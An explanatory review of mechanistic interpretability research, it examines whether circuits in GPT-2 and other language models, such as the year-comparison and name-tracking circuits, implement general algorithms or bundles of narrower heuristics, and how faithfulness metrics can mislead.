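# Algorithms and heuristics in language model circuits: how to tell them apart, and whether it matters

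## What is a circuit, and what counts as an algorithm or a heuristic?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as turning that computation into algorithms people can understand, roughly as one might recover source code from a compiled program. Much of the field studies circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say produces the model's behaviour on some task.

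Circuit studies tend to end by describing an algorithm in words, for example that the model compares two years, or that it finds the repeated name and drops it. Later work re-examined a number of these mechanisms and in several cases found a mixture of narrower rules, while a few were as general as first claimed. It therefore matters how to tell an algorithm from a mixture of narrower rules, and whether knowing which one a model uses helps predict what it will do on untested inputs.

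### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and a late layer can read what an early layer wrote unless something in between has deleted it.

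A layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, so at the end of a sentence, a head can fetch a name from the beginning. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model in many circuit studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The MLP works on one token position at a time, and its units are called neurons. A neuron fires when the incoming vector fits a certain pattern, which pushes the output towards some tokens. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama3-8B that fires on subtraction prompts whose answer is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the number tokens in that range.

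After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one (for example, Paris minus Rome). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer.

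The logit lens applies the model's final unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It is a quick way to look for an intermediate variable, a value that the model computes on the way to the answer, such as "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". The lens often gives meaningless tokens in early layers, so failing to find "Texas" there is only weak evidence that the model hasn't computed it. Even if "Texas" does appear, one has to intervene to show that the model uses it.

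### A circuit study from start to finish

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of GPT-2 small, went through every step, so it is a convenient example to follow.

Wang and colleagues studied the task of finishing a sentence that introduces two people and then repeats one of their names. If Mary and John have gone to a shop and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The researchers generated their examples from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Each template keeps the grammar fixed while the names vary, so any difference between two runs comes from the names. Strictly, the findings therefore cover only sentences of that form. Over more than 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference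 of 3.56.

The next step was to intervene on the model's activations, the numbers that each component outputs. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, and save the activations from both runs. They then rerun one prompt, replacing a single component's activation with the saved value from the other run. If the answer changes, that component carried relevant information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which ones restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows which ones break it. Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which alters a head's output only along chosen connections. They worked backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that affect them directly,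 then the heads that influence those heads, and so on.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, so researchers have to choose what to put in its place. Zero is a poor choice because later components may rely on the average value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, add that zeroing can push a model into states that it never enters in normal use, so a drop in performance doesn't prove that the component mattered. They prefer to use activations from another prompt. Wang and colleagues used average activations over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

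The researchers then keep only the parts of the model that matter. Wang and colleagues kept 26 attention heads, about 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Hanna and colleagues automated this step by estimating the effect of every connection in the model and taking the strongest until the circuit recovers at least 85% of the full model's performance.

Faithfulness is the check on the result. It measures how much of the task performance remains when everything outside the circuit is gone. The usual normalised form, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, state explicitly, is

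F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the performance measure, M the whole model, C the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the whole model, 3.3 for the circuit and 0.5 for the empty one. Then F = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. If the empty model had already scored 2.0, the same circuit would get only 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65, because it would be adding less to what the model does without any information about the particular prompt. A value below 1 suggests that the circuit lacks some useful parts. A value above 1 suggests that it has left out parts that pull against the right answer.

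A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. Marks and colleagues define the empty model by replacing every activation with its average, while Hanna and colleagues define it by running the model on the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues subtracted no baseline. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so they reported that it kept 87% of the performance. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks ablation methods down into six choices and finds that no two of the published studies it compares make all the same ones. A score of 0.9 may therefore mean different things in different papers, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that the worse of two circuits can even rank higher on faithfulness.

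The last step is to describe in words what the circuit does. For the names task, the description is: identify all the names so far, remove any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues matched each step to a class of heads and supported the match with separate experiments on those heads. The evidence for the description comes from those experiments, because the 87% score applies only to the list of 26 heads and would be the same if the description were different.

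### Four ways to recognise an even number

An algorithm is a single procedure that uses intermediate variables and handles every input of a task the same way. A heuristic is a rule that applies to only some inputs or gives only partial information about the answer. Lookup retrieves a stored answer for a particular input, with no computation shared between inputs. A shortcut reaches the right answer while skipping a step the task is supposed to require.

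A hypothetical hotel has even-numbered rooms on the left of the corridor and odd-numbered rooms on the right. A model has to answer prompts such as "Room 40 is on the left. Is 40 even?" The test set has rooms 10, 40, 70 and 250 on the left, and rooms 13, 37, 91 and 255 on the right. Four different mechanisms answer all eight prompts correctly. Their answers for two more rooms distinguish them. Both rooms have even numbers, so the correct answer is "yes" for each, but one is on the right-hand side, where the hotel's even-numbered rooms normally aren't.

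| Mechanism | What it does | Eight test rooms | Room 46, left | Room 60, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Takes the last digit, finds its remainder on division by two, answers "yes" if that is 0 | 8 of 8 | yes | yes |
| Lookup | Retrieves a separate stored answer for each of the eight numbers | 8 of 8 | no entry | no entry |
| Heuristic | Pushes towards "yes" if the number ends in 0; otherwise the default, "no", stands | 8 of 8 | no | yes |
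| Shortcut | Answers "yes" if the prompt contains "left" | 8 of 8 | yes | no |

Accuracy on the eight rooms can't distinguish the four candidate mechanisms, and a circuit study on the same eight prompts might not either. Whichever mechanism the model had, a researcher could find the components behind it, ablate the rest and get a high faithfulness score, and "the model checks whether the number is even" would look like a fair summary. Two extra prompts are enough to identify the mechanism in the toy case because we know all four candidates in advance, which we don't with a real model.

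Shortcuts of this kind occur in practice. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. On data balanced across gender and profession, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 24.4% on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession.

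A model seldom performs a task with a single heuristic. It could have one rule for numbers that end in 0, another for numbers that end in 46, and a third that makes "no" more likely after a 5, and add up their effects. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both robust algorithms and memorised answers. The borders between these categories aren't sharp. Ten rules, one for each final digit, would classify every whole number correctly, and it is disputed whether such a set still differs from an algorithm. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that compact general circuits coexist with cruder heuristics inside one model, so it makes sense to classify the mechanism behind a particular task rather than the model as a whole.

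### Why researchers expected algorithms

A good part of the expectation goes back to very small networks that had one job. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 on reaching 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised them and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. The researchers then worked out from the weights what the trained network computes:

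1. It places each input on a circle. For a given frequency k, the number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2πk/113, and b gets the same treatment.
2. It combines the two angles with the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), and it adds these values up over five frequencies to get the logit for c.

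A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 20 and c = 7, a+b−c is 113, so all five waves peak together and, with equal weights, sum to 5. For the neighbouring candidate c = 8, the waves don't all peak together, and the sum is about −2. This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues found that ablating the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it.

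This fits the definition of an algorithm about as well as anything in a neural network could, because the activations contain the intermediate variables and one procedure serves every pair. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) called it a "completely understandable algorithm". Elhage and colleagues had already set out to find simple algorithmic patterns in tiny models that would carry over to larger ones, and this was a striking example. The grokking work also encouraged a choice between two explanations, memorisation and a general algorithm. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that in modular addition only two families of circuit matter for the network's training error, one that memorises and one that generalises. A language model could instead have learned a collection of heuristics, so we can't infer that it has learned the algorithm just because it answers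 questions that it can't have memorised.

The toy result has held up reasonably well. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in image-generating networks that do modular addition on pictures of numbers. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing only the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, which penalises large weights during training and, in their network, gradually removed the memorised answers. A language model learns arithmetic incidentally, from text that is mostly about other things, and there is no strong reason to assume that training pushes it towards one compact procedure in the same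 way.

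## Does GPT-2 compare years or recall which years come later?

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, looked for a numerical mechanism in an ordinary language model, GPT-2 small. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a two-digit number above 32.

The prompt contains only one complete year, and GPT-2 has to raise the probability of every ending that would make a valid second one. So "GPT-2 compares two years" is an inaccurate summary of the result.

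### The task and its two metrics

The researchers filled one template with 120 nouns for things that have a duration (war, dynasty, pilgrimage) and with start years ending in 02 to 98. They left out years such as 1700 because GPT-2's tokenizer treats each of them as a single token, so "17" followed by "00" as separate tokens would never appear in normal text.

Write YY for the ending of the start year and p(y) for the probability that the model gives to the ending y. The two metrics are:

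- probability difference = (sum of p(y) for all y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for all y ≤ YY)
- cutoff sharpness = p(YY+1) − p(YY−1)

Probability difference and cutoff sharpness both run from −1 to 1. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference without using the start year, but its cutoff sharpness would be 0 on nearly every prompt. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on probability difference and 6.0% on cutoff sharpness. Its most likely ending was valid every time, so researchers can't test whether a circuit reproduces its mistakes, as they can on other tasks.

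Neither metric distinguishes "greater than" from a looser tendency to name a slightly later year. GPT-2's probabilities drop 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because wars and dynasties in its training text rarely last longer. The evidence for greater-than therefore comes from what the components do.

### How the start year reaches the late layers

For the corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the ending of the start year to 01. A component that receives 01 instead of 32 should push up nearly all endings, including the wrong ones, and the probability difference should fall. Path patching backwards from the logits gave the following account (GPT-2 small numbers its layers 0 to 11):

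1. At the start-year token, three heads in layer 0 and the MLPs of layers 0 to 3 prepare a representation of the ending.
2. Seven heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the last position to that token and carry its content over. The logit lens, applied to their output, ranks the start year's own ending above every other token in the vocabulary. After "1732" that is "32".
3. MLP 8 works mainly through the MLPs after it. Patching its direct effect on the logits cost 14% of performance, while patching its effect through later MLPs cost 39%.
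4. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the endings above YY. MLP 11 does something similar but favours roughly the next 50 years, which puts a ceiling on how long the event lasts.

To check the circuit, the researchers fed the real start year only to these late paths, from the seven heads onwards, and fed 01 to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's (a plain ratio with no baseline subtracted). In the reverse experiment, with 01 inside the circuit and the real year outside it, the difference was −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong endings than on right ones. These results are good evidence that the researchers had found the right components, but they reveal less about how the MLPs determine which endings are later.

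### How neurons add up to a cutoff

Each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons adds a(YY) × w(y) to the score of ending y, where a(YY) is how strongly the neuron fires for the given start year and w(y) is a fixed pattern over endings. Changing the start year can scale this pattern up or down but can't change its shape. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because the cutoff has to move with the start year, from 33 for 1732 to 61 for 1760.

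Neurons added together can approximate greater-than. Suppose one neuron fires for start years in the thirties and raises all endings above 35, while another fires for the sixties and raises all endings above 65. Together they put the cutoff within a few years of the right place for both decades, and more neurons would make it more accurate. The real neurons that Hanna and colleagues found are less tidy. One favours late endings whatever the start year, one lowers all endings when the start year falls in about the last decade of the century, and one contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50. The ten most important neurons add up to a rough version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 to a better one.

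Individually, these neurons are heuristics in the sense defined earlier, much like the subtraction neuron in Llama3-8B. But an MLP that implemented an exact comparison would also have to write its answer as a sum of fixed patterns. The difference is that a shared variable, such as position on an internal number line, would set how strongly each of its neurons fires. The inputs to the late MLPs do lie in order of start year. Yet removing the directions that carry this order changed performance little, and erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. We would expect a much larger drop if the MLPs simply used position on a line, although they could be using the information in some nonlinear form.

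*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reanalysed the same layer with a transcoder, a replacement for an MLP that is trained to reproduce its output with only a few units active at a time. The units that varied most across start years fire on certain ranges of years and boost the endings that come later. A handful of these units performed as well as many more of the MLP's neurons, though even the full transcoder performed worse than the original MLP. If the transcoder is a faithful approximation, MLP 10 holds a fairly small set of rules, each covering a range of years within the century.

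These rules probably aren't specific to the template. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) ranked MLP units by their importance for the year task and looked at what activates them in ordinary Wikipedia text. Some of the top units in layer 10 respond to dates, as in "published in 1758". These descriptions come from a language model's summary of 20 passages per unit, so they are only suggestive.

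### Prompts where the circuit transfers and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues then changed the prompt but kept two-digit endings as the output. The last column gives the share of the model's performance that the original year circuit recovers by itself.

| Prompt | Right ending | GPT-2's prediction | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | above YY | above YY | 98.8% |
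| Price range of a luxury item, from 17YY dollars to 17... | above YY | above YY | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | above YY | above YY | 67.8% |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | below YY | evenly spread around YY | not in use |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | above YY | YY again | not in use |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | below YY | above YY | over 90% |
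| "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | below YY | above YY | over 90% |

For the rising list of numbers, the researchers had to add MLP 7 and two more heads to reach 90.3%. So related tasks share most, but not always all, of the circuit.

Completing the "is smaller than" prompt correctly requires the operation that the circuit performs, but GPT-2 uses other heads and MLPs and repeats the number it has just read. GPT-2 makes the opposite mistake on the two prompts at the bottom of the table, where it should give a smaller number but runs the greater-than circuit and answers too high. Patching parts of the circuit improved the answers on these two prompts, which is strong, direct evidence that the circuit causes the error.

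GPT-2's behavior on lists of random numbers suggests what activates the circuit. The next number in such a list could correctly be higher or lower, but after a short list GPT-2 usually continues with a number higher than the last, and the same circuit is responsible. This preference fades as the list grows and is gone by 20 numbers. GPT-2 may guess by default that a sequence rises, and stop only when the context gives it enough reason to.

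### Memorisation, generalisation or something in between

Hanna and colleagues said they had no conclusive answer to how the MLPs compute greater-than. They allowed that the circuit could work internally as a lookup table, in which heads deliver YY and MLPs boost the endings memorised as later than YY. If so, the BC prompt triggers a correct table in a context where it doesn't apply.

They doubted that GPT-2 uses a general mathematical mechanism, because the causal evidence for ordered number representations was weak and the model failed at related operations such as less-than. They also argued against plain memorisation, because the model identifies the relevant number and activates a dedicated mechanism in several kinds of sentence. They placed the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematics, and wrote that it "does not reflect full mathematical competence".

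The transfer to prices and reworded sentences rules out stored answers to whole sentences. GPT-2 could still be using a lookup table keyed to a number's last two digits, because every test uses the same hundred or so number tokens. Checking for such a table by withholding some start years from training, as Nanda and colleagues did with number pairs, would require retraining GPT-2.

The misfires show when the circuit runs but little about how it works, because a comparison procedure and a lookup table would both produce numbers that are too high. GPT-2's failure on "17YY is smaller than 17" is evidence against a general grasp of number, but weaker evidence against an algorithm that handles only rising spans, because the circuit never ran on that prompt.

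The most informative evidence comes from the neurons, many of which are used for a whole range of start years, which counts against pure lookup. GPT-2 probably combines an algorithm with heuristics. It carries the start year to the last position with a single procedure that works the same way for every start year, but the step that makes later end years more likely looks more like a collection of heuristics. That would change if someone found a variable representing the order of the years that the neurons depend on.

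### What later studies add

The circuit soon became a benchmark. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) and *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024) scored automated methods by how well they recover its attention heads. Both methods did well, which supports the choice of heads, but neither study searched for MLPs, where the disputed step takes place. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) recovered the established circuit by tracing the routes between components in a single run of the model, without patching. *Beyond Components* (2025) looked inside individual heads and suggests that they find the year token in different ways, with several directions contributing in head 1 of layer 9 and a more narrowly targeted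 pattern in head 9 of layer 6.

The original caution is missing from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which uses the circuit as an answer key for AI systems that do interpretability research. Its table lists MLPs 8 to 11 together as a "Greater-Than Computer" that implements the mathematical comparison. Hanna and colleagues had found no greater-than pattern in MLP 8's output and had not ruled out a lookup table in MLPs 9 to 11. The 2026 paper's table also includes head 1 of layer 6, which Hanna and colleagues added only for the rising list of numbers.

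Other models seem to retrieve the year differently. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) ran the task on three models with about a billion active parameters each, all of which got 99.6% of prompts right. In each model, Xu ablated the five heads that attend most selectively from the last position to the start year. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia 1B and by 0.6 in OLMo 1B, where the margin between right and wrong endings shrank but the top answer usually stayed right. In OLMoE it fell by 4.6 points, less than the 6.0 points lost after ablating a group of heads that attend to the preceding token. Xu tested only heads, so the late MLPs could still do the same thing in all three models. The setup also calls for some caution, because Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in the names task only 57% of the time, against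 99.3% in the study by Wang and colleagues.

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer model trained to imitate the outputs of the twelve-layer GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, report that it puts 0.750 of its probability on valid later endings, against 0.855 for GPT-2, and so retains 87.7% of the performance. They describe the comparison heads of layers 9 to 11 as absent from the smaller model and conclude that the mechanism has moved to layer 4. Head 1 in that layer attends to the same tokens as head 1 in GPT-2's layer 9, with a mean correlation of 0.945.

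This does little to undermine the 2023 account, because the two papers disagree about which components compare the years. In the original circuit, head 1 of layer 9 fetches the start year and the MLPs make later endings more likely. DistilGPT-2 has an MLP in each of its six layers, and Faumi and Sumanathilaka find the largest contributions in the MLPs of layers 4 and 5 and in the layer-4 head. That is roughly what the original account would predict for a shallower model.

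The two heads may also be similar because one began as a copy of the other. DistilGPT-2 was initialized from every other GPT-2 layer, so its layer 4 could well have started as a copy of GPT-2's layer 9. In that case, training preserved an existing head. A matching attention pattern shows only which tokens a head attends to, and the 87.7% compares the outputs of two models, so it isn't a faithfulness score for any circuit. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they didn't verify the full causal chain. The neuron analysis would have to be repeated on DistilGPT-2's last two MLPs to learn whether they build the cutoff from the same kind of partial rules.

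## Does GPT-2 track names by the algorithm first described?

The names task, which the literature calls indirect object identification (IOI), has its doubtful step in the attention heads, whereas the year task has it in the MLPs. Wang and colleagues summarize how GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" in three steps: it finds the names, removes "John" because it occurs twice, and outputs "Mary". IOI has since become one of the most studied tasks in the field, and most of the problems found with the summary concern the second step.

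### The heads behind the three steps

An attention head compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. Four classes of head do most of the work in the names circuit:

1. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write down where it was.
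2. Induction heads reach the same result by another route. Normally, an induction head continues a repeated pattern: if "A B" has occurred and A comes up again, it attends to B and raises B's score. Here it attends from the second "John" to the word after the first one, and later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John".
3. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) act at the last word, "to". They place about half of their attention on the second "John", and what they pick up there changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
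4. Name-mover heads also act at "to". They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The copying step has strong support. Wang and colleagues calculated what each of the three name-mover heads would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The list of heads was incomplete, though. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so GPT-2 has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

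### The circuit avoids a place more than a name

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on either the name itself or the position where it first appeared. If they passed on the name, the name movers would avoid "John" wherever it occurs. If they passed on the position, the name movers would avoid that position, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues found both signals and called them the token signal and the position signal.

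To separate the two, they replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on altered sentences. For example, swapping the names in the first clause inverts the position signal but keeps the token signal, because the second clause still repeats "John". The table gives the logit difference after each replacement. A negative number means the repeated name has the higher logit.

| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
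|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal from an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone is enough to make the model choose the wrong name, while inverting the token signal alone isn't. Wang and colleagues fitted the six numbers with a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

The formula 2.31P + 0.99T estimates the logit difference. P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. Position accounts for about 70% of the combined effect (2.31 out of 3.30). With the position signal inverted and the token signal unchanged, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, while the measured value is −0.99. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference.

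So the second step, "remove any names that occur twice", is slightly inaccurate, because the heads mostly mark a location to avoid. Avoiding a location has the same effect as removing a name in the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, since each location in the first clause holds one name.

It is less clear what "position" means here. Wang and colleagues expected it to mean the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. They had ruled out absolute position, since a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a different answer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. In layer 5, which contains some of the induction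 heads, the study found features that fire on a repeated name according to whether its first mention came before or after "and". The earlier test couldn't have detected this, because a longer opening changes neither the distance between the mentions nor which side of "and" the first mention is on.

If the 2024 account is right, the intermediate variable is something like "the repeated name was the first of the pair", which is narrower than the three-step summary implies. All 15 templates used by Wang and colleagues introduce the two people as "[name] and [name]", so their results don't show whether the same heads would work on a sentence like "Mary met John at the store".

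### Prompts in which both names repeat

Repeating both names tests the three steps directly. Wang and colleagues tried prompts with a middle sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of these, up from 0.7% on the normal prompts. When the middle sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence didn't by itself cause the errors. The researchers said they didn't fully understand the model's behavior on the prompts that repeated both names.

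Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed this up with 200 prompts of each of three kinds:

- Base: the normal prompt, in which only "John" repeats
- DoubleIO: the same prompt with "Mary was happy" inserted before John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice
- TripleIO: the DoubleIO prompt with another insertion, "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice

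The algorithm, applied literally to DoubleIO, removes both names and leaves nothing to output. On TripleIO, a version that removes only the most frequent name would output "John". The next table shows the actual results. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, with no baseline subtracted.

| | Base | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of the full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
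| Logit difference of the original circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness of the original circuit | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

Nainani and colleagues report that the model prefers the right name about 89% of the time on DoubleIO. Converting the average logit difference into a probability between the two names gives the same figure, 1/(1 + e^−2.118) = 0.89, so it is probably better read as the right name's share of the probability than as the share of prompts on which the model prefers that name. It isn't comparable with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues got by counting normal prompts. The same conversion gives 0.77 for TripleIO.

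The algorithm predicts the wrong outcome on both variants, but it may help explain why each extra "Mary" makes the model less confident in "Mary". We would expect this if the heads that detect repetition were now acting against her name too. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues also give a looser summary, in which the model predicts the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. This version gets the right answer on all three kinds of prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model's margin shrinks.

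### Why the circuit does better than the model

The extra repetitions barely reduce the isolated circuit's performance, and on TripleIO its logit difference is more than twice the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this to how researchers run a circuit in isolation. They named the effect "S2 hacking" after S2, the label for the subject's second mention.

In the full model, the duplicate-token and induction heads respond to every repeated name. On a DoubleIO prompt they respond to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", and the S-inhibition heads receive both signals. The original circuit contains only the paths from the second "John", because no other name repeats in the prompts on which Wang and colleagues found it. Running that circuit alone means ablating everything else, including the paths from the second "Mary", so the circuit doesn't have to distinguish between two repeated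 names as the full model does. The S-inhibition heads receive only the signal from "John", the wrong answer, so they suppress it and the name movers copy "Mary".

The attention patterns support this explanation. For each head, Nainani and colleagues divided the attention that favours the right answer by the attention that favours the wrong one. In S-inhibition head 6 of layer 8, this ratio was close to 1 in the full model and above 2 in the circuit. The ratio was also higher in the circuit for one duplicate-token head and two induction heads. So the circuit's success on these prompts doesn't explain the model's success. A faithfulness of 2.586 is as much a failure to match the model as a score well below 1 would be.

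The full model's success seems to depend partly on two other S-inhibition heads, 3 and 9 in layer 7. They attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, where the second "Mary" competes with it. It isn't clear why. "John" is also the most recent name in these prompts, so a preference for the latest repeated name could explain this, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that do match the model on the new prompts. Both new circuits use the same 26 heads as the original. The DoubleIO circuit shares 110 of its 120 connections (92%) with the original, and the TripleIO circuit shares 110 of its 130 (85%). The two circuits recover about 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, respectively. The added connections carry information about the second and third "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. This makes the circuit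 worse at the task, so its performance is closer to the model's.

These overlap figures are slightly weaker evidence of reuse than they seem, because Nainani and colleagues found the connections by restoring paths to the old circuit, which guarantees a large overlap. A fresh round of path patching provides better evidence, since it found no new name-mover or S-inhibition heads. Even so, shared heads don't establish a shared algorithm. The three-step summary has no rule for choosing between two repeated names, yet the model evidently does choose. One clue to how is that both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the right answer comes first in the sentence. Head 2 of layer 2, which feeds the induction heads, attends much more to whichever name comes first.

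The object in the sentence may also affect whether GPT-2 succeeds, although the algorithm doesn't use it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects. It failed on 93.3% of the prompts in which John gave away "the keys", and on 7.5% of the rest. In other random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75%. But they counted a success only if the first word the model wrote was the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the scores of the two names. GPT-2 may continue "gave the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the house", which would count as a failure even if the model had not confused John and Mary. So the result is a good reason to vary the objects in a test set, but only weak evidence about how the model tracks names.

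### Different signals for different name orders

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already suggested that name order matters. It compared two prompts that differ only in whether Mary or John comes first. The attention heads were the same, but the features passing through them were quite different. With "John and Mary", the name movers found "Mary" through a feature for an entity that follows "and". With "Mary and John", that feature was of no use, and the model relied on one for the likely main topic of the text. The comparison used only two prompts, and Ge and colleagues called their interpretation non-rigorous.

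Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, made the comparison at scale. Their method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for every prompt from a single run of the model. It starts from the components that directly affect the right answer's score and works backwards:

1. Take a head that attends from one token to another, and split the vectors at both tokens into the contributions of all earlier components.
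2. Split each contribution again along the directions to which the head's matching of queries and keys is sensitive. Each piece is a candidate signal.
3. Remove the most influential candidates one at a time until the head no longer attends strongly to that token. The removed pieces count as the cause of the attention.
4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that sent those pieces.

For GPT-2 small, this gives circuits that average 85 components and 154 connections. Franco and colleagues traced prompts with both name orders and 15 wordings, keeping those that the model got right. They measured the distance between two circuits as 1 minus the share of their distinct signals that they have in common. If two circuits have 150 signals each and share 100, they have 200 distinct signals between them, and the distance is 1 − 100/200 = 0.5.

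GPT-2's circuits formed two distinct clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed a larger number of small clusters based on wording. Describing a single names circuit averages over these differences, and the differences that matter vary between the two models. In the multilingual model mGPT, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped by name order first and by language second.

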